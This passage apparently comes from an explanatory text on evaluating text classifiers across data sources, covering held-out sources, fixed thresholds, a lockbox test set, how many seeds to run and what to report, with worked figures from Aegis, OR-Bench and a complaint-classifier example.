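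With only five sources, a developer can leave out one for testing, choose settings by validating on each of the other four in turn, and repeat this for every test source. Each setting needs ten training runs, one for each pair of sources left out. The developer then trains five final models, each on the four sources not used to test it.

The threshold, like the checkpoint, should be chosen on the validation data and stay fixed for the final test. A threshold that suits one source often doesn't suit another, so accuracy should be reported alongside AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is also useful to compare false alarms at the same recall, since a model can lower its false alarms just by flagging fewer texts overall.

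Xiang and colleagues' study of Chinese research papers shows how a protected test set can help. They kept one set of examples, the lockbox, out of all model selection. Averaged over three seeds, their method for rare classes changed the results on paper titles as follows.

| Measure | Change on validation set | Change on lockbox |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.70 points | −0.08 points |
| Macro-F1 | +1.33 points | +0.26 points |
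| Balanced accuracy | +2.64 points | +1.22 points |

The new method improved accuracy on the validation set but not on the lockbox, where it was right on 45 predictions that the old method got wrong and wrong on 47 that the old method got right. Its gain in balanced accuracy was about half as large on the lockbox as on the validation set.

It is less clear that selection inflated the validation result. The validation gain of 0.70 points comes from 72 predictions against 51, and a difference of this size between the two sets could be chance. Pooling the three seeds counts each title three times, so the uncertainty is greater than it appears from these numbers. The lockbox came from the same collection of papers as the training data, so accuracy on it doesn't measure how well the method would work on another source.

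### What to report

A result on a new source needs more seeds than one on the training source. With n seeds per method and a standard deviation of s, the smallest difference that a comparison would detect 80% of the time is about

2.8 × s × sqrt(2/n)

With three seeds and s = 1.5 points, which is typical of the Aegis results, this is 3.4 points. For the false-alarm rates on OR-Bench, where s was around 15 points, it is 34 points with three seeds and 15 points with 15 seeds. Single runs on such a test are therefore of hardly any use for ranking methods.

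The report should give the mean, standard deviation and number of seeds for each source separately, along with recall for each class, because an average over sources can hide a large drop on one of them. It should also say how many settings were tried for each method and which data were used to choose among them, because almost any remedy looks good against an untuned baseline. Changing the test texts in ways that leave the correct label the same is an easy extra check. Writing the Aegis prompts in capitals lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 75.3% for the fully fine-tuned encoder and from 80.8% to 57.6% for the decoder with a head.

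The 200 messages about the new product category have already been used to diagnose the complaint classifier's problem. If the developer also used them to compare five remedies and kept the one that scored best, luck alone could raise its score by up to about 4 points. The company should label another 400 messages about the new products and not use them until it has chosen a remedy and a cut-off. At an accuracy near 50%, 400 messages would give a margin of error of about 5 points either way, which is small enough to recognise an improvement to 60%.
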